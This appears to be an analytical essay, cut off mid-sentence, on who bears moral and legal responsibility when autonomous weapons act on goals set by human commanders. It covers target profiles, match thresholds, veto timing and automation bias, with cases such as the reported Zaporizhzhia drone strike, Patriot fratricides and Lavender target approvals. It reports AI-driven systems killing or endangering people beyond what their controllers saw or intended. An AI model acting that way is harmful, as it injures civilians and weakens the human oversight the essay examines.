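# Responsibility for autonomous weapons whose human controllers set goals

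## Controllers, goals and kinds of responsibility

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. People still choose its purpose, where and when it may strike, and within what limits, but software determines which object it hits. The question of responsibility is who must answer, morally and legally, for the result.

In an invented example, an officer orders a machine to destroy the fuel tanks in one district of a town. The machine finds a tank, strikes it, and kills people sheltering beside it whom the officer never saw. She did not order an attack on them, or choose which tank to strike or when. An operator launched the machine, an engineer wrote the description of a fuel tank that it uses in its search, and a more senior officer approved its use. Who must answer for the deaths? A drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July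 2026 raised the same question. A controller is anyone who directs such a weapon. The commander is the controller who orders its use, and the operator is the controller who works the system.

### Direct and indirect control

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same one. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also explains how such weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. This does not require artificial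 intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the American directive excludes mines from its scope. A missile that homes in on an object a person has already chosen does not qualify, even if software steers it.

Much therefore depends on what "select" means. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not, because it is a class of objects. By this test, an officer who marks three fuel tanks on a photograph has selected the targets, whereas an officer who orders an attack on "fuel tanks in this district" has chosen a class and the machine selects the individual targets.

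Whether a commander has chosen what a weapon hits can change during a mission. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then hunt for them one at a time, it is doubtful that the commander's original choice still covers what they hit.

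Under direct control, a person chooses each target and triggers each attack. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopter drones struck airfields deep inside Russia, came close to this. The drones could correct their flight after losing the radio signal, but operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security.

Control can also take three indirect forms. Under goal-setting control, a person states the desired result and its limits, and the system chooses the actions. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. The person who launches it decides to attack radars but does not choose a particular one. Under supervisory control, the system acts while a person watches and can correct or stop it. For example, close-in guns shoot down incoming missiles while an operator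 stands ready to cancel. Under joint-activity control, people and machine share a task, and each adjusts to what the other does. The company Scale AI has described software agents that would process incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander. If the commander rejected a proposal, the software would plan around the refusal. The ICRC treats such decision aids separately from autonomous weapons, but they still affect responsibility because they influence what a commander chooses to attack.

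One strike can involve several of these forms. In the fuel-tank case, if the operator watches a video feed and has an abort button, the officer sets the goal and the operator supervises.

Military writers more often sort weapons by whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop". In-the-loop weapons correspond roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class, and on-the-loop weapons to those that an operator supervises and can override. The phrases describe where a person sits in the sequence from search to strike, but not what that person decides. An operator in the loop may have studied a building for hours before choosing it, or may be approving the twentieth target that software has marked on a screen that hour. The hardware does not determine the operator's position either. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive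 said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. As Just Security points out, that would put the operator in the loop. The officer who ordered the attack on the fuel tanks may be neither in the loop nor on it, although her decisions sent the weapon to them.

### Kinds of responsibility

The order, the launch, the engineer's target profile and the approval from above all caused the deaths beside the fuel tank. Causal responsibility is easy to establish, but it does not settle who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect, so that his moral responsibility is open to doubt. Legal responsibility is different again, because the law has its own rules of proof and its own list of offences. A court may acquit an officer who is morally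 to blame, and a state may have to pay for damage that was no individual's fault.

Moral responsibility may come in several kinds. David Shoemaker (2011) distinguishes three in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. Talbert (2016), in a review of Shoemaker's later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains what each one assesses. Attributability concerns character. An act is attributable to an officer if it reflects what she cares about, for example if it shows indifference to the people who live near her targets. Answerability concerns judgment. She can be asked why she did one thing instead of another, but only if she was able to weigh the reasons for the alternative. Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and she is open to anger and sanction if she fails to show it.

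Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with a marriage. Every anniversary, George misses Martha's hints about what she would like and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting, disappointed in him. In a second version, George has had several affairs, and Martha swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. In a reply, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) denies that these are different kinds of responsibility. She argues that if Martha finally lost her temper over the carnations, George's conduct would be the same, so her outburst could not change the kind of responsibility he bears. For Smith, accountability is answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others, though she allows that legal punishment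 may have further conditions.

Smith's objection is a good one against the theory, but the two words remain useful for weapons, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving a penalty. Here, a person is answerable when others can rightly ask for her reasons and she owes them a reply. She is accountable when she is open to sanction, blame or a duty to repair. The officer owes an explanation of why she chose fuel tanks, that district and that hour, even if her reasons turn out to be good and she may therefore deserve no penalty. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. A ministry could not meet that claim by paying them.

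### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on a wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John pressed the button freely, but if he thought it was a light switch, he seems blameless for Mary's injury.

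Ignorance does not always excuse, though. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign describing what the button does. Most philosophers accept that his ignorance does not excuse him if he is to blame for it, but they disagree about when he is. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that he is culpable for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that it was wrong and what might result. Few careless people would meet that standard. Opponents reply that his beliefs can count even if he was not thinking about them at the time, since otherwise anyone could escape blame by choosing not to think. An officer who skips the test reports on a weapon is in much the same position as John.

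A second dispute concerns how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Some philosophers require her to believe that an event of just the kind that happened might follow. Others require only the belief that somebody might get hurt, and under the usual formula the harm need only have been reasonably foreseeable. An officer who sends a weapon after a class of objects, such as fuel tanks, cannot say who will be standing next to the one it finds, but she can often know that people live near such objects. The looser standard seems better for war, because a strict enough version of the other would also excuse many artillery commanders.

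An officer who sets goals for an autonomous weapon is more likely to lack the knowledge needed for responsibility than the control. The ICRC (2026) explains that the environment and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit. It is less clear whether the officer also lacks control, because the weapon would not have flown without her order.

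A supervisor is often better placed to know about a particular attack, since she may see it coming. But a stop button gives her control only if she has time to press it. The Department of Defense exempts some operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave an operator very little time to intervene.

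When a commander plans with software, the conditions of knowledge and control become somewhat harder to meet. She sees the battlefield partly through the software's summary, so what it leaves out can limit her knowledge. Because she develops the plan through an exchange with the software, it can be hard to say afterwards which parts she chose. Her final approval may therefore suggest more control than she had.

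In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) describes a case in which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to steer. It drives into a hole. The technician on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the route was based on data the vehicle gathered after landing.

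Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which it seems right to hold someone responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Sparrow applied the idea to war, arguing that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

Unlike a mine, Matthias's vehicle changes its own rules as it runs, but a weapon need not learn to count as autonomous. When a weapon does not learn, the user's ignorance comes more simply from not knowing what would appear in front of the sensor. That ignorance is easier to remedy, which makes it a weaker excuse.

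### Command by intent

Officers set goals for their subordinates long before autonomous weapons existed. Armies call this mission command, or command by intent. The commander states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate works out the means. The Department of Defense applies the idea to weapons in its definition of an "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and "commander's intent" allow.

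If the officer had given the fuel-tank order to a lieutenant, and the lieutenant had killed the people beside the tank, few would think that nobody was responsible. The lieutenant could have refused the order. He could also have understood its purpose. If the aim was to stop the enemy's trucks, and he found the tank empty with families camped around it, he could see that the attack no longer served that aim and hold his fire, even though nobody had foreseen the families. If he fired anyway, a court could try him.

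Designers can build in a partial substitute for a soldier's refusal. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and that it otherwise break off or obtain further operator input. This works only for limits that somebody thought of beforehand and that the sensors can detect. It may well fail to protect the families around an empty tank, either because nobody anticipated them or because the sensors can't detect them.

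When an autonomous weapon takes the place of a human subordinate, nothing similar replaces the subordinate's trial. On one influential account, blame is a demand addressed to someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson argues that such a demand makes sense only if its target can understand it, and R. Jay Wallace argues that it is reasonable to hold people to account only if they can take part in an exchange of criticism and justification. A lieutenant can take part even when his reasons are bad, but a device that matches heat patterns to a stored profile cannot. Superior responsibility is the legal rule that commanders answer for subordinates' crimes they culpably failed to prevent or punish. It fits autonomous weapons badly for the same reason, since the machine commits no crime.

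Either the human controllers and makers must then answer for whatever the lieutenant would have answered for, or nobody does. The ICRC places the legal duties on commanders and combatants, who must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. It treats the decision to launch as always a human one, even where advocates of these weapons describe the system as "deciding". The same paper excludes from its scope the question of how to hold users accountable for the harm in practice.

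## What a controller decides when setting a goal

Launching an autonomous weapon is a human decision that follows several others. The officer in the fuel-tank example must specify what she wants to achieve, what kind of object the weapon should attack, where, for how long, and which places it must not attack. Software then turns her order into instructions for the weapon, which may fly out of radio contact before it picks a target. Each step determines only part of the outcome.

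### From the desired effect to the launch

The officer wants to stop the enemy's trucks and decides that destroying the fuel tanks in one district will do it. She instructs the weapon only to destroy the tanks. Before the launch, she can use intelligence reports to find out whether the trucks get their fuel from that district, but the weapon cannot check this afterwards.

The officer next chooses a target profile, which other people usually made long before. Engineers can write one by hand, but developers increasingly train software on example pictures. Such software learns categories like "military truck" or "person" from thousands of images, according to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report on the Zaporizhzhia strike. It derives its own rules from the images, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. When the officer picks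 "fuel tank" from the available categories, she can't inspect the rule behind the label, but she can ask which pictures the developers used, how the software performed in trials, and when they last updated it. Updates matter because recognition software needs a continuous supply of real-world data to stay accurate as the enemy finds new ways to hide, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

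Such a profile also needs a threshold, the degree of resemblance at which the software treats an object as a match. A high threshold means the weapon fails to attack many real fuel tanks, while a low one means it attacks more things that only look like them. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many mistaken strikes to risk for each fuel tank destroyed, and that person may be an engineer who knows nothing about the district.

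The officer's choice of area affects how often the weapon is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software recognises 90 percent of fuel tanks and mistakes 2 percent of other large objects for them. In a depot with ten fuel tanks and twenty other large objects, it would match, on average, nine fuel tanks and less than one other object. If the officer widens the area to a district with the same ten fuel tanks and a thousand other large objects, such as water tanks and silos, it would match nine fuel tanks and about twenty other objects. The software's error rates are the same, but most of its matches are now mistakes. An officer who knows only that the weapon is "90 percent accurate" could easily miss this. She could avoid the error by asking what else is in the district.

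The time window determines how out of date the controller's information may become. If she studies the district at noon and gives the weapon until one o'clock, she assumes that little will change in an hour. In Just Security's example, the tank formation scattered within twenty minutes. She cannot know who will walk past a tank at 12:40, but she can find out whether it is market day, when the streets are likely to be crowded.

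The officer's staff can draw forbidden zones around the hospital and the school, but a cellar where families began sheltering last week stays outside every zone until someone reports it. If a zone rules out attacks but not overflight, a weapon can still crash there on its way to somewhere else.

### Turning the order into machine commands

Until recently, someone had to enter most of these choices as settings, or steer each vehicle by remote control. The Pentagon wants officers to be able to state them in ordinary language. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) said the orchestrator would translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a mixed fleet of vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan,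 whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group runs the challenge with DIU and the Navy, said that people should be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" without clicking through menus.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives examples of orders from the guidance for companies. One tells five craft to take up a particular formation, which leaves little to interpret. Another tells vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The line is a place on a map, but the order does not define "threat", which could mean any vehicle, any armed person, or only something that has opened fire. A human subordinate would interpret the word from training and the situation. The Orchestrator would also have to interpret it, and the officer might not learn how it had done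 so.

This ambiguity makes it harder to separate translation from targeting, as some of those involved hope to do. OpenAI is taking part through partner companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two people familiar with the plans said that its technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no targeting authority. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials want the same limit on generative AI in general. The limit is sensible and works well for orders about formations. But if an order leaves open what the vehicles may attack, translating it into exact instructions partly determines their targets.

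The other difficulty is staying in contact with the vehicles. The guidance warns that enemy jamming or terrain may cut the link, and requires the Orchestrator to keep working when that happens. It also requires the interface to show operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". Whether she can still intervene is one of the things an operator most needs to know before giving an order. She might, for example, give a risky order because the screen misled her into believing she could recall the vehicles when the link was already down.

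Donovan set a higher standard: the human should always understand what the system is doing and why. No interface can meet that standard while the vehicles are out of contact. At best, it can show the controller that she no longer knows what they are doing. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes the problem as subordinating many self-directing drones to a human, "or at least to human judgment", and calls the second phrase closer to actual American policy. An officer can use her judgment to shape an attack even when she cannot watch it.

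The Pentagon has not yet published results. Companies had until 25 January to enter, and test rounds were planned for roughly the following six months, according to the guidance. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department named no winners but announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

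A related programme, Swarm Forge, held its first experiment on 8 January 2026. A leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three mock tanks within seconds of each other. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both accounts could be true if the leader drone only had to find the targets the operator had already marked, but they suggest different answers about who selected the tanks. If Auterion's account is right, a person selected them and the software controlled only which drone went where and when. That would make the swarm semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

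Later versions may leave more decisions to the software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reports that the Pentagon's request for proposals calls for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command", and for "in-field learning" that could adjust the match threshold and the classes of target during a mission. If the software made these changes itself, the weapon could attack using a different target profile from the one the officer approved.

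### Loss of contact, selection and attack

When a weapon loses its radio link, it may carry on, wait or return, depending on what its designers chose in advance or, if they provided a setting, what the operator chose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before the launch still counts for liability. An officer who sends a weapon into an area where the enemy is known to jam radio should therefore treat the launch as her last decision about it. Some weapons carry no radio, so the launch is always the last decision for them.

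The weapon selects its target late in the flight. CSIS puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about one kilometre, and at up to two in ideal conditions, so nobody can identify the particular tank until the weapon is fairly close. If several objects match, the software chooses between them by a rule, such as taking the nearest object or the best match. The officer may not know which rule it uses, although she could ask. The rule can matter a great deal if one tank is in a field and another is beside a block of flats.

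The officer makes her decisions minutes or hours before the attack. Software that recognises only tanks will attack a tank even if people are beside it, and when she sets the goal, she can know only how likely it is that people will be there.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. The New York Times published the details in August, relying on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

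According to them, the operators programmed the drone to fly to one gas station. Someone had also loaded pictures of the terrain so the drone could follow landmarks, and had trained its software to recognise certain kinds of object, including propane tanks. Near the station, the software chose the exact target. In earlier Russian and Ukrainian drones, a pilot picked the target and software took over only for the final approach.

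Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could see the terrain pictures and the code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise. Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from reporters' photographs of two other drones that failed to explode. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

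The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a radio link either, and the minicomputer could have served for navigation alone. The claim that the software selected a target therefore depends mostly on the code. Ukrainian officials have described the code, but outsiders cannot yet check it, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The code also shows only what the drone could recognise, not what it was aiming at when it crashed, so Kramer writes that the target was "most likely" propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, accepts the account and considers this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The account is probably right in outline, since several kinds of evidence fit it and none contradicts it.

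The drone never reached the tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. The three people died because the drone flew into a wall. The software did not select them as targets and, as far as anyone has reported, did not misidentify them. Headlines have tended to give the impression that the choice of target caused the deaths, as in Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

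The choice of target raises questions about whoever decided that propane tanks at gas stations were a proper thing to attack and trained the software to find them. The software may not have malfunctioned. Local air-defence officials told the New York Times that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment offices. The crash raises questions about whoever judged the drone's steering good enough for a city. Remotely piloted drones hit walls too, so the crash is not distinctive of autonomous weapons. A pilot might have seen the building in time, but this drone had no link that would have let anyone intervene.

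Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". It is true that they didn't select a victim, but they chose more than a category, because they also picked a particular gas station in an inhabited city. They could see from a map what stood around it, and anyone would expect to find people at a gas station by day or night. Even if the drone had flown perfectly, it would have attacked a tank of explosive gas there. The operators could foresee that somebody might die without knowing which tank the drone would select. How the law would treat that foresight is a separate matter.

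The operators' choice of a single station also makes the case less clear-cut under the Pentagon's definitions. If the tanks at that station form a "specific target group", the operators selected it and the drone was semi-autonomous. If each tank is a separate target, the software selected the targets. Most of the news coverage takes the second view without discussing the first.

### The test near Bakhmut

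An earlier Ukrainian test left far more decisions to the drones. It became public on 10 June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates it to around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Soldiers sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front and then began to search. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Futurism quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area to check the outcome, which he gave as "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

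The evidence for this test is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. It comes mainly from Kokhanovskyy, who was not present because a military unit ran the test. He also has a stake in the subject. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and thinks Ukraine should relax its rules, which bar fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The journal describes the test as a one-off.

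If his account is accurate, the soldiers defined the targets almost entirely by area, instead of with the usual target profile. They had to be right that everyone in that section of the front was an enemy they could attack, which they could have checked reasonably well beforehand by watching the area. They did not have to trust the software to tell a tank from a silo. But they could not have known in advance whether a man the drones found would be wounded or trying to surrender, and the instruction made no exception for him.

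The two cases suggest that how much freedom a machine has is a poor guide to the danger for civilians. In Zaporizhzhia the software could choose from only a few objects at one site, but the site was in a city. Near Bakhmut it could attack anything, but on a stretch of front that probably had few civilians.

### How a goal can go wrong

The drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to carry out its goal, but a weapon that works perfectly can still do harm its controller did not want. The fault may then lie in the goal, in how the goal was translated, or in what happened after the launch.

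An officer states a goal badly when her order permits something she would have ruled out had she thought of it. For example, an order to strike "fuel tanks in this district" includes the heating-oil tank behind the hospital, so a weapon that strikes that tank has done what she ordered. She can't easily plead ignorance, because she could have found the mistake in her own wording by asking what else it covered.

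A goal is badly translated when the controller's order was sound but the machine's instructions did not match it. For example, she may have meant armed vehicles by "threat", while the software applied the word to every vehicle. What she could know about the mismatch depends on the interface. If it showed her the instructions in a form she could understand, and she approved them without reading them, her ignorance is her own fault. If it showed her only the order she gave, the makers are more answerable for the error than she is.

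The weapon may also correctly pursue a sound, accurately described goal after circumstances have changed. For example, the families may arrive beside the tank ten minutes after the launch, or the enemy may leave and the townspeople come to collect the remaining fuel. Whether the officer is at fault then depends on how likely such a change was and how long she let the weapon search without new information. Investigators may not be able to tell from the damage alone which of these things went wrong. They would need the order, the machine's instructions and the sensor data. With drones like those near Bakhmut, they may have only the order and the instructions, because the drones send nothing back and destroy themselves on impact.

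## Supervising a weapon with the power to stop it

In the fuel-tank example, an operator with a video link and an abort button may see the families beside the tank, although the officer who gave the order could not have known they would be there. If the operator does nothing and the families die, she seems to share the responsibility. How much she shares depends on whether she could really have stopped the attack.

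### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed supervisory control from the 1960s for remote machines in space and under the sea. Signal delays made it impractical to steer these machines movement by movement, so a person gave a computer instructions and stepped in when something went wrong. Sheridan's supervisor plans the work, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. In armed forces, the commander usually does the planning, and other people do much of the instructing. An operator who only watches a screen therefore does less than Sheridan's supervisor, and may not know what the attack is for.

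In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of automation. In its best-known later version, the computer at level five acts only if the person approves. At level six it gives her a limited time to veto the action, and at level seven it acts first and informs her afterwards. A weapon with an abort button belongs at level six. If she has too little time to use the button, the weapon works in practice like one at level seven.

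Firlej and Taeihagh point out in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) that a weapon can be more autonomous in some functions than in others. A Samsung sentry gun, for example, finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire by itself. Knowing what an operator supervises therefore requires knowing which function she can interrupt.

An operator with a veto must act to stop the weapon from firing. If she is distracted, confused or cut off, the weapon attacks, whereas one that needed her approval to fire would do nothing.

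### What a veto needs

A veto gives a supervisor real control only if she can perceive the planned attack, understand it, and act in time, and has the authority to stop it.

Perceiving the attack takes more than a video feed, which may show the fuel tank clearly but not the cellar where people are sheltering. To understand the attack, she needs to know which object the weapon is about to hit and have some way to tell whether it is the right one. If her only information is the software's conclusion, such as a box on the screen marked "fuel tank, 94 percent," she can only agree with it or guess. Firlej and Taeihagh quote the American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little if any judgment.

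*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a duty but not the power to carry it out. An operator who must telephone a superior before aborting is in this position if the weapon reaches its target before the superior answers. An operator is also in this position, to a lesser degree, if her unit punishes her for every needless abort and never asks about the attacks she let through.

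Time is the easiest condition to check because it takes only arithmetic. If a system carries out twelve engagements in sixty seconds, one supervisor has five seconds for each. Suppose she needs one second to notice a new mark on the screen, two to look at the picture, and one to press the button and send the signal. That leaves her one second to judge, assuming the engagements are evenly spaced and she never looks away. If a proper check takes twenty seconds, she can check three of the twelve, and the other nine go ahead unexamined.

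A designer could give her more time by slowing the weapons down, or by employing four supervisors with three engagements each. The designer could also let her make one decision about the whole group, such as to shoot at everything approaching the ship above a certain speed. That may be reasonable on the open sea, where little besides a missile would match the description. But she would then make her decision when the goal is set, and would no longer supervise the separate attacks. In a street, she would need more than the five seconds that suffice against a missile over water.

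A supervisor who meets all four conditions can still be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made as an American Ranger officer in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and they clearly were. His sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, since men who expect an enemy are more likely to see one. A screen that combines several sensors could mislead an operator in the same way. Ramos thinks software might have helped him by pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat.

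### Patriot, Vincennes and Gaza

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to them. The crews could have intervened, but the organisation had taught them to leave the system on its automatic settings, and crews who usually do so probably get little practice in doubting it.

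Overruling the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

Reports from Gaza describe people approving targets that software had suggested. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender, which they said had marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military replied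 that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

Kahn and colleagues side largely with the military on how long approvals took. In a footnote that relies on a Washington Post investigation, they judge that the reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders would need the army's own approval records to establish how long the checks usually took, because a written rule requiring independent examination does not show that analysts had time for one, and the one officer who gave an account may not have worked as the others did.

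The dispute matters because responsibility depends on which account is right. Analysts are largely at fault if they skipped checks they had time to make, but commanders made the more important decision if they accepted a known error rate and a pace that allowed only a glance. Although Lavender is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon, an analyst who approves its suggestions needs much the same things as an operator with a veto.

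### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Most experiments on these tendencies concern pilots or doctors, so Horowitz and Kahn designed one around a military task. Their study, published in 2024, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

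Respondents had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

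Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an operator trust an algorithm more without making her better at checking it. However, their study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

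In the untimed practice rounds, respondents got an average of 2.65 out of five right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing may do well to change her answer on the advice of a source she believes has been tested. The 23 percent therefore shows how much people relied on advice, and only some of that reliance was bias.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias itself. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the algorithm's advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds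 where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, and by then many more people had used AI tools. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, although the difference in the main result remained after adjusting for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

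They also report that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the source was well tested, and treat this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the source described as well tested was wrong as often as the untested one. The cadets were responding sensibly to what the researchers told them, as an operator would to a manufacturer's claims, which can be false.

The two groups scored about the same on algorithm aversion, at 44 and 45 percent. These figures are hard to interpret. The calculation uses about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with algorithmic advice in total, so the figures seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with correct advice and who had nothing to change.

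A supervisor with a veto is in a harder position than anyone in these experiments. Respondents formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, but she usually sees the machine's choice first. She also accepts that choice by doing nothing, whereas respondents had to act to accept wrong advice. The advice they received was wrong about half the time, while a weapon that an army was willing to use would presumably be right far more often, which could make her less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Real supervisors would probably miss more of the machine's errors than the cadets did.

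### Measuring the supervisor's contribution

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on what a person adds to a decision that she shares with a machine. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, treats the two as parts of one system that collects information, analyses it, selects an action and carries it out. Human responsibility is the proportion of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when one knows everything the machine did:

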